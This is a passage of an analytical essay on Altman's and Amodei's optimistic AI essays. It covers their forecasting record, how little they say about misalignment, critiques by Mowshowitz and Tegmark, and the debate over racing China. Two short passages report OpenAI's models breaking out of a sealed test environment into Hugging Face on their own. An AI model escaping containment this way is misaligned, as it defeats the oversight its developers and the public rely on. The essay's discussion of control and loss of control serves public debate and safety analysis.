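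Witten also points out that the Yang-Mills proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and says that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. Witten's account fits Amodei's argument about biology, that discoveries wait for decades because too few talented people work on them. A sceptic could still conclude that the AI supplied more labour than insight, but Altman's prediction did not require an AI system to invent a whole field, and a proof that had defeated specialists for decades is a novel insight by any ordinary standard.

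Amodei's date has been less accurate so far, though he hedged it more. His definition of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems, but also writing extremely good novels and surpassing Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and success in mathematics doesn't show that AI can do either of those. Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might arrive in one to two years, which moved his earliest date to 2027. But he had only said that 2026 was possible, and an error of a year or two would still make him far more accurate than someone who expected no powerful AI until the middle of the century. Altman's prediction about robots is for 2027, so it can't be judged yet.

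Many experts did expect to wait that long. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. When the survey asked instead about machines being able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought carefully about their answers. Both this survey and another, in which 76% of researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI, came before the mathematical results of 2026. Those results weaken the more sceptical forecasts, but they come from a field where a computer can check the answer, so they are weaker evidence about work where nobody can check it.

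The prediction that this would feel manageable has a more mixed record. Wonders did become routine quickly. Hindustan Times describes leading mathematicians gathering at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, excited by the new results but already nostalgic for early 2026, when only people did serious mathematics. Many of them complained that AI companies were flooding the field with almost impenetrable papers. The prediction that it would happen "uneventfully" fared worse. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's technology broke into Hugging Face on its own in July. However, nobody permanently lost control of AI, and most people could presumably still enjoy ordinary pleasures such as swimming in lakes.

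### What accurate dates mean for the charge

If Altman and Amodei were roughly right about the dates, the charge of hype is weaker. Readers who believed them in 2025 were better prepared for the mathematics of 2026 than readers who dismissed them. That was a service to the public, and it supports the defence that they gave people early notice.

Any complacency the essays caused does more harm if their short timelines are accurate. Suppose a safety law takes three years to pass and put into effect. If superintelligence arrives in March 2030, legislators must start by March 2027. A reader who stopped worrying in June 2025 and took two years to start again would miss that date. If the forecasts were far too early and superintelligence arrives in August 2046, legislators could start as late as August 2043, so the same two-year lapse would do almost no harm.

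Readers also put more trust in an author whose predicted dates prove accurate, and they may extend that trust to claims nobody has tested. Someone who saw Altman's forecast for 2026 come true might reasonably believe him about robots in 2027, but it would be a mistake to believe him about adaptation for the same reason. Knowing what OpenAI was building helped him predict what its systems would do, but gave him no special knowledge of how societies would cope. The five physicists could accept a proof they did not fully understand because Lean had checked it, but no program can check in the same way that an AI system will stay under human control.

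Altman became less confident about this part of his forecast. On 30 November 2026 he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. In the statement, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* prints in full, he warned that AI systems "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". He had not turned against the technology, and that week he predicted that progress would speed up again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*. In 2025 he had offered the previous five years as a guide to how the coming ones would feel, but Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes him as saying that if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four, "that would be very bad".

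## What the essays say about misalignment

The essays that made Altman's optimism famous contain little about AI that people cannot control, the danger he described in November 2026. Critics say the same of Amodei's essays. Judging the complaint requires looking at what each author wrote about risk and what he told readers he was leaving out.

### The passages on risk

Amodei's first paragraph, about 120 words long, is entirely about risk and his reputation for worrying about it. He then says he will probably keep talking a lot about dangers, because he thinks market forces will bring many of AI's benefits anyway, "unless the risks derail everything", while people can do a great deal to change how likely the risks are. He uses the word "risk" about AI eleven times in the essay. Eight of those uses come before he defines powerful AI, and he doesn't say in any of them what might go wrong.

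Misalignment comes up only in his list of things that limit what intelligence can achieve. He writes that some goals can't be reached without breaking laws, harming people or damaging society. An aligned AI would not want to do such things, he says, adding in brackets that "if we have an unaligned AI, we're back to talking about risks". He mentions alignment by name only in that sentence.

His later chapters contain more specific warnings. He would consider it "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched developed countries and did little for poor ones, and he notes that automation could make it harder for some countries to industrialise. He worries that people who refuse AI's benefits will fall further and further behind. He expects AI to improve propaganda and surveillance, and calls AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate". In the long run, most people may have nothing to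 contribute to the economy, which could lead to "exploitative or dystopian" arrangements.

All of this could happen with AI that does exactly what its owners want. In a footnote, Amodei also expects powerful AI to help build even more powerful AI, but he discusses only how much that would speed up science, not whether people could control the result.

Altman makes a general 60-word concession near the end of *The Intelligence Age*, which Fox Business printed in full in *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think*. He writes that the challenges are complex and "extremely high-stakes", that it will not be "an entirely positive story", and that people owe it to the future to work out how to deal with the risks, but he doesn't say what those risks are. The dangers he does name are wars over scarce computing power, AI that mostly serves the rich, and changes in the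 labour market. Axios summed up the first two as "distribution problems". He softens the third by adding in the same sentence that most jobs will change more slowly than most people think.

Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI 83 The Mask Comes Off*, complained that Altman treats AI throughout as a "mere tool" whose abilities all serve what humans want. This assumption limits which dangers can appear in the essay. A tool can be scarce, be unfairly shared or put people out of work, but it has no aims of its own and so cannot be misaligned in any serious way. Mowshowitz also quoted Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI. Miotti had set Altman's sentence about jobs beside Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

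Altman writes more about misalignment in *The Gentle Singularity*. Near the start, he warns that "a small misalignment" multiplied by hundreds of millions of users can do a great deal of harm. Towards the end, he writes that there are "serious challenges", that "we do need to solve the safety issues", and that the best way forward might begin with solving alignment.

The table gives a rough count of the words in each essay. The count covers descriptions of a danger and plans for dealing with it, but not footnotes.

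| Essay | Total words | Words on any risk | Words on misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | 13,500 | about 1,100 (8%) | 23 (0.2%) |
| *The Intelligence Age* | 1,100 | about 170 (16%) | none |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | 1,740 | about 260 (15%) | about 100 (6%) |

Amodei, who has the stronger reputation for worrying about AI, gave misalignment less than a quarter of the words that Altman gave it in 2025, even though Amodei's essay was nearly eight times as long. Word count is a poor measure of emphasis, however. Amodei wrote that most people underestimate how bad the risks could be, presumably with misalignment among them, and a reader who believes him has reason to worry more. Altman does not tell readers in either of his essays that they underestimate the danger. Most of his longer discussion of misalignment in *The Gentle Singularity* describes the plan.

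### Altman's two-step plan

Altman's first step is to solve the alignment problem, which he defines as being able to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems learn and act towards what people "collectively really want over the long-term". The second step is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country hold too much of it. Users would have a lot of freedom within broad limits set by society. Altman expects people to make plenty of mistakes at this stage, and some things to "go really wrong", but he thinks society is resilient and will learn quickly.

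It makes sense to ensure that people can correct a system before giving it to everyone, because they can then learn from their mistakes with it. This order is also a real concession to safety critics, since it implies that nobody should distribute superintelligence widely until alignment is solved.

Mowshowitz first objects that Altman names a goal but gives no method. He asks how anyone is supposed to solve alignment, especially if the solution has to keep working once the system is widely distributed. Wide distribution makes the task harder because a developer can monitor and withdraw a system that runs on its own computers, but a system held by millions of people has to stay safe even though some of them may try to change it. One of Mowshowitz's readers added that nothing in the essay suggests solving alignment might be hard.

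Altman gives no method for solving alignment, building robots or colonising space, which is fair in a short essay for the public. He does give reasons to expect progress on robots and space, such as AI that speeds up research and robots that build more robots, but he gives none for alignment. He also doesn't say what should happen if alignment, his first step, takes longer than building superintelligence.

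Mowshowitz's second objection is that the two steps may conflict. He asks how individual users can have much freedom if every AI system acts towards what people collectively want. Suppose a woman asks her AI to run a campaign against a new railway line that most of the country wants. An AI that follows the collective will would refuse, which would limit her freedom.

Altman's "broad bounds" could make the steps compatible. The collective will could set the limits, and within them each AI could do what its user asks, much as the law lets people campaign against popular projects but not bribe officials. Keeping AI in line with the collective will would then depend almost entirely on those limits, which would have to rule out uses that are harmless when one person tries them but ruinous when everyone does.

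Mowshowitz raises an example of this kind of harm when he asks how a world of widely shared AI would avoid "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence by handing more and more decisions to machines. A company that lets AI run its purchasing may beat one that doesn't, so its rivals have to follow. People may end up with little say in the economy even if no user breaks a rule and no AI disobeys. Limits on what each user may do would not obviously prevent this.

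Mowshowitz's third objection is that Altman leaves the hard questions to society. Altman writes that the sooner the world starts discussing the limits and the meaning of "collective alignment", the better, but he proposes no limits himself. Mowshowitz calls this passing the buck and doubts that society can have that discussion seriously. He also wonders what "society" would mean once its most capable minds were AI systems.

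The complaint is partly unfair. If Altman had announced the limits himself, critics would have asked what gave the head of one company the right to set them. He could still have proposed some for debate.

Mowshowitz defends Altman's similar silence about economic policy. The journalist Matt Yglesias wanted Altman to say which new policies a much richer world should consider. Mowshowitz answers that the money doesn't exist yet, that anyone who names painful trade-offs early will be attacked for it, and that people can settle such matters later with superintelligent help. But he adds that this works only "if we are all still alive and in control over the future". That condition depends on alignment, so Altman cannot put off questions about alignment in the same way.

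### What the social media example teaches

Altman writes 100 words on misalignment, and nearly half are about social media feeds, which serve people's short-term impulses over their long-term wishes. Mowshowitz reprints an exchange in which two people who work on AI risk disagreed about whether this example describes the right problem.

The forecaster Eli Lifland said he was most worried that people would be unable to align superintelligence with any goal, and less worried that they would be able to align it only with short-term goals. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, thought Altman's account seemed right. He argued that people who can give AI a long-term goal can obviously give it some goal, so Altman's target already includes the ability Lifland wants. Ladish considered Altman "wildly optimistic" about reaching the target but saw nothing wrong with the target itself. Lifland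 replied that the example still gives the wrong impression.

Ladish is right about the passage's definition, because anyone who could guarantee that AI acts on humanity's long-term wishes would also have solved Lifland's problem. Lifland is right about the passage's example. The engineers behind a feed choose a measure, such as the time people spend scrolling, and the algorithm optimizes for it very well. If they chose a better measure, they would get a better feed. Lifland instead fears that developers of superintelligence will choose a good aim, train the system on it, and get a system that pursues a different one.

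Mowshowitz likes the example of feeds more than Lifland does, because it makes people ask whom an AI is aligned with. The feeds serve the companies that own them quite well. He points out that even a feed that served each user's true wishes might not serve everyone's, if it was so good that people spent too much time on it or if it never pushed them to make new friends. But he thinks fixing a feed is relatively easy, because everyone knows how to do it and why companies don't, and that the general problem is "vastly harder".

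Readers who know misalignment only from this example will probably picture a nuisance that regulators could deal with by fining a company. Altman's earlier remark about "a small misalignment" gives a similar impression. It describes a minor fault that does great harm because hundreds of millions of people use the product, so the danger grows with the number of users. Neither passage would lead a reader to consider that a single misaligned system inside a company's own data centre, if it were capable enough, could cause a loss of control without having any users.

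### The conditional forecast defence

The best defence of the essays is that one can forecast what happens if AI goes well without denying that it may go badly. A surgeon who describes life after a successful transplant is not claiming that transplants always succeed, and the patient may need the description to decide whether to have the operation. Someone deciding how much risk to accept for the sake of powerful AI also needs to know what it could offer.

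The defence fits Amodei much better than Altman. Amodei states his condition, "if everything goes right", in his second paragraph and repeats it near the end, where he adds that he doesn't know whether the world he describes is realistic. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks alignment will fail by default, liked the essay a lot. In *AI 86 Just Think of the Potential* (2024), he calls it a great exercise and says people need to keep AI's potential in mind.

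Mowshowitz complains that Amodei "assumes a can opener", by which he means aligned AI. The phrase comes from an old joke in which an economist, stranded on an island with only tinned food, begins his solution by assuming he has a can opener. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei makes the assumption openly, but thinks his writing then makes it easy to forget, so readers may mistake the best case for the expected one.

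Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 75% chance that AI stays under human control, an 80% chance of a good outcome if it does, and no chance of one if it doesn't. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 75% of 80%, or 60%. A reader who forgets that the 80% assumes human control would overestimate the overall chance by 20 percentage points.

The true chance of a bad outcome in this example is 40%. Loss of control accounts for 25 points of that, and other dangers, such as dictatorship or mass poverty, account for 15. The second, forgetful reader puts the total at only 20% and attributes all of it to the other dangers and none to loss of control. Such a reader might campaign hard for a fair distribution of AI's benefits without ever asking whether anyone can control AI.

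Forgetting that the 80% estimate assumes people keep control misleads readers more when losing control is more likely. If the chance of keeping control were 99%, the correct total would be about 79%, and a reader who remembered 80% would be almost right. If it were 25%, the correct total would be 20%, and the same reader would be far too confident. A critic who relies on this argument therefore has to show that misalignment is reasonably likely. Amodei gives no figure for how likely people are to keep control.

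Besides alignment, the future Amodei describes requires the world to stay economically normal for five years or more after powerful AI arrives, while AI itself becomes only slightly more capable. Mowshowitz would find that very surprising. If it had a 50% chance even when people kept control, Amodei's future would have a 30% chance in the example, half the earlier 60%. The other possibilities aren't necessarily bad, and some could be better than anything in the essay, but a reader would be wrong to expect the particular world Amodei describes.

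The text alone cannot show whether readers forget the condition. One commenter under Mowshowitz's post remembered it, calling the assumption of alignment "extremely clear" and quoting Amodei's remark about unaligned AI as proof. He also thought the assumption explained why Amodei expects change at a pace that society can absorb, because an aligned AI would refuse to go faster than society wanted. Mowshowitz doubted that Amodei meant this and wished Amodei had been far more explicit. People who comment on long posts about AI risk are also more likely than most readers to notice a bracketed remark about alignment.

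Amodei's essay gives some support to Mowshowitz's worry. Amodei reminds readers of his conditions when the obstacle is human. He says that rapid growth in poor countries is "not what happens by default", and that the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely". But when he summarizes the chapter on biology, he calls the compressed 21st century his "basic prediction" and doesn't repeat that the AI has to be aligned. A reader who takes this difference at face value will conclude that politics is less certain to go well than AI.

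Altman's claim to the same defence is weaker, because he makes most of his promises before he mentions the plan and doesn't word them as conditional on solving alignment. He writes that the rate of new wonders "will be immense", and that people will build ever more wonderful things for each other. The condition appears only late in the essay, and readers have to infer that it applies to the earlier promises.

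### When leaving something out amounts to downplaying

Leaving out a danger can mislead readers who rely on the text to tell them about such dangers. A cookbook that never mentions road accidents doesn't downplay them, because nobody reads it to find out how safe driving is. But if the leaflet that comes with a medicine lists headaches as a side effect and leaves out liver failure, patients will reasonably assume headaches are the worst they need to fear. If it said that the serious side effects were in a separate leaflet, patients would at least know to look for it.

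An author downplays a risk by omission when readers would assume the account is complete and the missing part would change their minds about something important. By this test, *The Intelligence Age* downplays misalignment. Altman himself raises the subject of AI's downsides and names wars over chips and changes in the job market, but he leaves out the danger he had once ranked above all others. The phrase "extremely high-stakes challenges" is a hint, but the only examples the essay gives are shortages and jobs.

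Amodei mostly passes the test. He tells readers at the start that he is describing the upside, that serious risks exist, and that people underestimate them. This reads like a disclaimer that the risks are covered elsewhere, but he did not publish his sequel about the dangers until 15 months later. Axios says he wrote it to jar people.

Amodei does worse when he moves from describing the future to giving advice. Advice has to work in a world where alignment may fail, and following it may change how likely failure is, so it can't take alignment for granted as a description can. In his chapter on governance, he recommends the entente strategy without considering how it would affect the chance of keeping AI under control. Mowshowitz finds it strangest to take alignment for granted here, because how people solved alignment would largely determine who held power afterwards. For example, if the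 solution was AI that obeys whoever owns it, the owners could become very powerful, even in a democracy.

*The Gentle Singularity* is harder to classify because Altman mentions alignment and makes it the first step of his plan, but doesn't say how difficult it is. Only the phrase "robustly guarantee" suggests a demanding standard, and soon afterwards he says that most of the path ahead is "now lit". His example is also one that any social media company could fix. Together, these choices make the central problem of his plan look like routine work that engineers will finish. He could have prevented much of that impression by adding a sentence saying that nobody yet knew how to take the first step.

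## Whether the hopeful picture supports a race

The only policy Amodei argues for at length in his essay is the entente strategy, under which a coalition would try to build powerful AI as fast as it could. The strategy is therefore a useful test of the complacency charge's last premise, that lower urgency makes catastrophe more likely. If readers who feel calm about misalignment are more willing to support a race, and a race makes people more likely to lose control of AI, then their calm raises the risk of catastrophe.

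### How the entente strategy works

Amodei starts with hopes that failed. US policymakers once expected free trade to make China more liberal as it grew richer, and people initially believed that the internet would favour democracy. Since AI can help both "good guys" and "bad guys", he wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, to protect themselves and to prevent abuses inside authoritarian countries. His "current guess" at how to achieve this has five parts:

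1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain it needs to build AI.
2. It scales quickly, which in practice means training larger models on more chips.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and to the equipment for making them.
4. It uses AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick.
5. It offers a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy.

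Amodei compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Under his strategy, the coalition's adversaries would become isolated as more countries joined, until they were better off giving up the contest and taking the benefits too. He calls the best result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He took the strategy's name from a forthcoming RAND paper that set out roughly the same approach.

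Amodei calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and says the strategy would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to offer other countries AI's benefits and when to pressure them. Most of the strategy requires only that AI be powerful, but the offer also depends on his hopeful picture, since a poor country has little reason to join unless AI really can cure diseases or make it richer.

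### Tegmark's argument

Tegmark replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. His argument has four premises:

1. If the West races to build AGI, China will race too.
2. Both sides will cut corners on safety in order to win.
3. People will probably learn how to build AGI before they learn how to control it.
4. AGI that nobody controls will take power from everyone, including the country that built it.

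Tegmark concludes that the entente strategy is against America's interests. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls this a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either finishes.

Most of Tegmark's evidence concerns the third premise. Ten years earlier, he writes, most researchers thought a system as advanced as GPT-4 was decades away, but by 2024 forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a weak form of AGI in 2027. Control had proved harder than many researchers expected. Companies mostly train language models not to say bad things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and he thinks research on controlling such combinations has barely begun. The leading companies spend much less on control than on capability,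 and many of their safety staff have resigned.

The evidence that AGI is getting closer has held up well, given what AI systems did in mathematics in 2026. The evidence about control is weaker. Resignations show that employees disagreed with their companies, but not how far anyone is from solving the control problem. Tegmark has run a safety research group at MIT since 2017, so his judgement deserves some weight. But researchers who misjudged how fast AI would improve could also misjudge how fast they will learn to control it.

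Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He says a company claiming to have a secret plan must be lying, because if it lost the race it would want the winner to have the plan too. Several commenters responded with plans. One proposed training AI on large artificial datasets that illustrate human values before it becomes capable enough to deceive its trainers. Tegmark answered that this plan contained no proofs and no numerical limit on the risk. The commenter agreed that it needed much more work, but thought several imperfect safeguards together could be enough.

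Tegmark's main complaint is that Amodei and other supporters of the entente agree with him that smarter-than-human AI could take over, and "merely disagree in predicting that they will not lose control". Amodei's advice to scale quickly depends on that prediction, but he gives no reasons for it in his essay.

### The alternative and its difficulties

Tegmark's alternative is to build tool AI now and postpone AGI. It relies on numerical safety standards like those regulators already apply elsewhere, such as a failure rate below one in a million per hour for jet engines and a meltdown risk below one in a million per year for nuclear reactors. He would restrict the development of AGI as well as its release, as governments do with research that could cause a pandemic.

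He does not think this requires the United States and China to trust each other. Countries adopted safety standards for drugs and aircraft for their own benefit and coordinated them later. He expects the same with AGI, because the Chinese Communist Party has as much to lose from an uncontrollable system as the US government does. Once both had banned such systems at home, they would have a reason to press other countries to do the same.

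The comparison with drugs has a weakness. A country that bans an unsafe drug gains even if its neighbour keeps selling it, but a country that gives up AGI could be at its neighbour's mercy if the neighbour builds it and keeps control of it. One commenter similarly said that leaders might accept some risk of losing control if they thought the other side would otherwise dominate them. Either government could also impose strict standards on consumer products while secretly building AGI for its armed forces.

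Another commenter argued that the best choice for the United States depends on three things: how likely a race is to end in loss of control, how bad it would be if only China had controllable AI, and how likely China is to stop if the United States does. A calculation with invented figures shows how these interact. Suppose a good outcome is worth 100 points to the United States, loss of control is worth 0, and China alone having controllable AGI is worth 30. Suppose also that the United States wins any race it enters, provided people keep control, and that China would face the same risk of losing control if it continued alone.

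| Chance that a race ends in loss of control | Value of racing | Chance of China stopping at which holding back becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 86% |
| 50% | 50 | 41% |
| 90% | 10 | 7% |

In the middle row, racing is worth 50 points. Holding back is worth 100 if China also stops but only 15 if it doesn't, so holding back is the better choice if China is more than 41% likely to stop. If China were certain to continue, racing would be better in every row, even with a 90% chance of disaster. This conclusion, which the commenter also drew, is a serious problem for Tegmark's claim that the only winning move is not to play. But as the risk rises, a smaller chance of China stopping is enough to justify holding back.

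The calculation is also a little unfair to Tegmark, who thinks competition itself makes developers careless. If China's risk fell from 50% to 20% when it had no rival to beat, the figure in the middle row would drop from 41% to 34%.

A RAND newsletter describes a study of whether the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. The example above is different because the United States would rather stop if it knew that China would stop too. Reliable inspections could therefore end the race in that example, whereas a true prisoner's dilemma would also require penalties for cheating.

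Inspections would be difficult. One commenter believed that both countries would agree to pause if each could confirm that the other had done so, but thought a pause would be much harder to confirm than limits on nuclear weapons. Another expected AGI to become cheap enough within ten years to build on a home computer. Governments would then have to watch private computers as well as data centres, which he thought they would never manage.

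Other commenters questioned whether tool AI is a separate option. Tool AI is controllable by definition, but a regulator can't tell from the definition whether a particular system qualifies. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an easy case because it does one narrow job. A general assistant that carries out tasks online is much harder to classify, and is also the kind of product companies most want to sell. Tegmark replied that developers should have to prove that such a system is controllable.

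Another reply was that a cautious country might race without intending to release anything. It could build AGI in a sealed laboratory, study how dangerous it was, and then decide what to demand of its rivals. The more dangerous AGI seemed, the harder someone who believed this would want to race. But the plan needs a laboratory that AI can't escape from, and OpenAI's models had already escaped from a sealed test environment when they broke into Hugging Face.

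### Whether a lead would buy time for safety

Amodei himself gives the most direct answer to Tegmark. In *ChinaTalk*, Schneider (2025) asked him how, after long worrying about races, he had come to favour restricting China's supply of chips. Amodei said that if the two countries were equally advanced, nothing would stop either from pressing on. He accepted the argument that American safety laws would let China jump ahead, calling it "absolutely correct". But if the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front.

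Amodei agrees with Tegmark that a close race makes developers careless, but he wants to escape it by widening the gap. He told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead either by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, so he prefers export controls, although he admitted that the whole approach "may be futile". His essay had listed scaling quickly and restricting chips as parts of the same strategy, but Tegmark's argument is strongest against scaling quickly. Restricting chips could slow one competitor without making the other go faster.

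Amodei had made the case for these restrictions a month earlier, in a Wall Street Journal op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), they wrote that by 2027 AI would "likely" be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. That is a firmer forecast than the heavily hedged one in his essay.

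Amodei gave more detail in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released models that came close to American ones at lower cost. He estimated that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips. He argued that smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but hardly a hundred billion dollars' worth. If China got millions of chips, he wrote, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China didn't get them, he thought the United States and its allies would lead at least for a time, and might make the lead permanent because AI can help build better AI. He said he wanted to keep China from military dominance, not from AI's medical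 and scientific benefits.

This last step weakens the claim that a lead makes AI development safer. A country that makes its lead permanent by having AI build better AI must keep each new system under control while development speeds up, so it can't also use the lead to go slowly. A head start could be used for Amodei's six-month delay or for his durable advantage, but the more of it a country uses for one, the less it has left for the other.

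The head start has also been smaller than his example requires. In January 2025 he judged that DeepSeek's model was close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) put the best American systems at least "several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, but warned that such estimates are uncertain. A country with a two-year lead can spend six months on safety and stay 18 months ahead, but with a seven-month lead it would end up only one month ahead.

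Anthropic blames smuggling, Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and "distillation attacks", in which those companies use fake accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them. It thinks stricter rules could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported in January that President Trump was easing the ban on chip exports to China, which Amodei compared to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Amodei could fairly say that nobody has properly tried his policy. Even so, American companies scaled quickly throughout this period, and the large lead that was supposed to make rapid scaling safe did not appear.

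A lead over China would not by itself make any American company slow down, because these companies also compete with each other. Amodei answered in the interview that Congress can bind them all with one law, which nobody can do for two rival superpowers. The six months of safety work would then depend on Congress passing that law in time.

### What evidence would justify stopping

Amodei did not rule out a pause. He was sceptical of cooperation with China but thought it worth trying, and guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer. He said that going further would take truly convincing evidence, for both governments, that AI threatened civilisation, and that producing it should be the "number one task" of people who want a pause. Tegmark instead puts the burden of proof on the developers.

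Tegmark's rule is more cautious, since evidence strong enough to persuade two superpowers might arrive only with the disaster itself, but Amodei's more realistically describes how rival governments behave. Neither man had strong evidence about China. Tegmark told a commenter that Chinese leaders seemed more worried about extinction from AI than Western leaders, while Amodei had heard that American delegations met with little interest in Beijing. Anthropic later reported that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, which is some evidence of those companies' habits but little evidence of what their government would agree to.

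Amodei has since moved somewhat closer to Tegmark's position on slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. But he has not given up the entente. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he again proposed a democratic coalition that shares supply chains and denies them to adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

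### Optimism or geopolitics

Some critics object to Amodei's view of other countries. Current Affairs, a political magazine, calls it "shockingly simplistic" to divide the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and opposes giving powerful AI to an American military that it considers a danger to others. Some of Tegmark's commenters asked why anyone far from both countries should prefer American dominance, given how often the United States has gone to war. Another replied that an elected government is more likely to use AI for the public's benefit. This dispute would remain even if everyone knew how to control AI, because bad governments could control it too.

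Another objection is that the contest may have no finish line. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes it as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, in which being first to AGI matters less. Anthropic also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests that one side will at some point win for good. If they are right, there is less reason to hurry, and Tegmark's picture of two runners approaching a single fatal line is also too simple. But a system that escaped control would be no less dangerous in a longer contest.

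The hopeful chapters are to blame for little of the push for a race with China. A reader could believe all of Amodei's medical forecasts and still reject the entente, and another could support it purely from fear of China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the aim of slowing China's progress to export controls that Washington introduced in October 2022, two years before Amodei published his essay.

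The optimistic assumption that matters here is the unstated one that people will keep control of AI. One of Tegmark's commenters pointed out that permanent dictatorship through AI requires someone to control the AI, so its probability is the chance that people keep control multiplied by the chance of dictatorship if they do. Suppose dictatorship is 60% likely if people keep control. Someone who is 90% sure that people will keep control should then put the risk of dictatorship at 54%, far above the 10% risk of losing control, and may well want democracies to hurry. Someone who thinks people have only a 20% chance of keeping control should put the risk of dictatorship at 12% and the risk of losing control at 80%. These two people could hold the same views about China and still disagree about whether to race.

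Anthropic kept the same assumption in its 2026 paper, which describes two versions of 2028. America leads in one and China has nearly caught up in the other, but American developers don't lose control of their own systems in either. Readers who judge the danger by these two scenarios may feel great urgency, but only about China. They could then support a race that makes misalignment more dangerous, even though they aren't complacent about AI in general.

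## The authors' reasons for writing, and how scholars read them

Near the start of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives four reasons why he and Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits, and in one he anticipates part of the complacency charge. Altman has said much less about why he writes, so readers have had to guess. Some critics suspect that both men wrote to serve their companies, and two scholars have searched the essays for patterns that the men may not have intended.

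### Why Amodei held back

Amodei gives leverage as his first reason for focusing on risk. He expects market forces to bring many of AI's benefits anyway, so he thinks he can achieve more by talking about risk.

His second reason is that a company that praises AI's benefits can sound like a propagandist, or seem to be distracting from the downsides. He also thinks it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", financiers' term for praising an investment they own.

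He also wants to avoid grandiosity. Many public figures, including heads of AI companies, put him off by talking as if they had a personal mission to lead humanity into the world after AGI. He considers it dangerous to think of companies as shaping the world alone, or to describe practical technical goals in religious terms.

Finally, he dislikes the subject's association with science fiction, which he thinks makes it seem unreal and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

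Amodei's worry about propaganda comes closest to the complacency charge, but it concerns how a company would look, while his critics care about what its readers would believe. Readers may trust a hopeful essay with sensible caveats more than a sales brochure because it looks less like propaganda. If such an essay does make people complacent, its restraint could add to the effect.

Amodei's dislike of science fiction may also have influenced what he left out. A machine escaping its makers is one of the genre's oldest plots, so wanting to avoid its tone would have given him a reason to keep that danger in the background. He doesn't say he did this, but it would help explain why an author known for worrying about AI wrote so little about misalignment.

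### Why he wrote anyway

Amodei wrote because he thinks fear alone doesn't motivate people enough. He wants to give them something to fight for, an outcome that would leave everyone better off and persuade them to set aside their quarrels. He includes detail because he thinks a concrete vision advances discussion more than a cautious, abstract one. He hopes that a group of experts in biology, economics and other fields will write a better version.

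This is in tension with Amodei's point about leverage. If the benefits will mostly come anyway, an essay about them is worth writing only if hope changes what people do about the risks. He assumes that it does, and experiments can test this. At the end of the essay he asks everyone to help prevent the risks and fully realise the benefits, but he doesn't say what to do when the two conflict.

He later described the connection the other way round, telling the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that he felt obliged to warn about the risks because the world could be so good if people got everything right. He added that he and Anthropic had often described AI's benefits better than people who call themselves optimists or accelerationists. This suggests he may also have written the essay so that people would take his warnings more seriously, since warnings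 about a technology are easier to dismiss when they come from someone who seems to dislike it. The essay's opening, where he denies being a "doomer", also fits this motive.

Two other interviews make it unlikely that Amodei meant to make anyone complacent. Interesting Times' *Anthropic's CEO*, an interview by the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, begins with what Douthat calls the essay's "utopian vision". But the introduction also quotes Amodei saying that AI is moving so fast and is "such a crisis" that people should put almost all their effort into getting through it.

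In late 2024, Dario Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he was optimistic that people would find meaning, but worried about the economy and even more about the abuse of power (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). That matches his essay, where he writes more about dictatorship than about misalignment. But he was comparing the abuse of power with economic problems, so the remark doesn't show that he worried less about losing control of AI.

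### What Altman left readers to infer

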